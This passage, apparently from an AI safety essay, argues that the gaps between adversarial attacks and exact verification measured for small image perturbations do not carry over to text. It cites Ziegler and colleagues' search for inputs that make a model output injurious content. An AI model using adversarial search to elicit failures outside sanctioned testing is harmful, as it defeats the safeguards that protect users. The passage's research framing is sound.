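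The small gaps between attacks and exact answers also don't carry over to inputs beyond small perturbations. Researchers measured those gaps on problems with a known starting point, nearly continuous pixel values and an error that a computer can recognise. In Ziegler and colleagues' task, the searcher had to choose the starting point, replace whole words and ask a person whether each result was a failure. Exact verification would require a formal definition of an injury, and a real-world catastrophe would be even harder to define.
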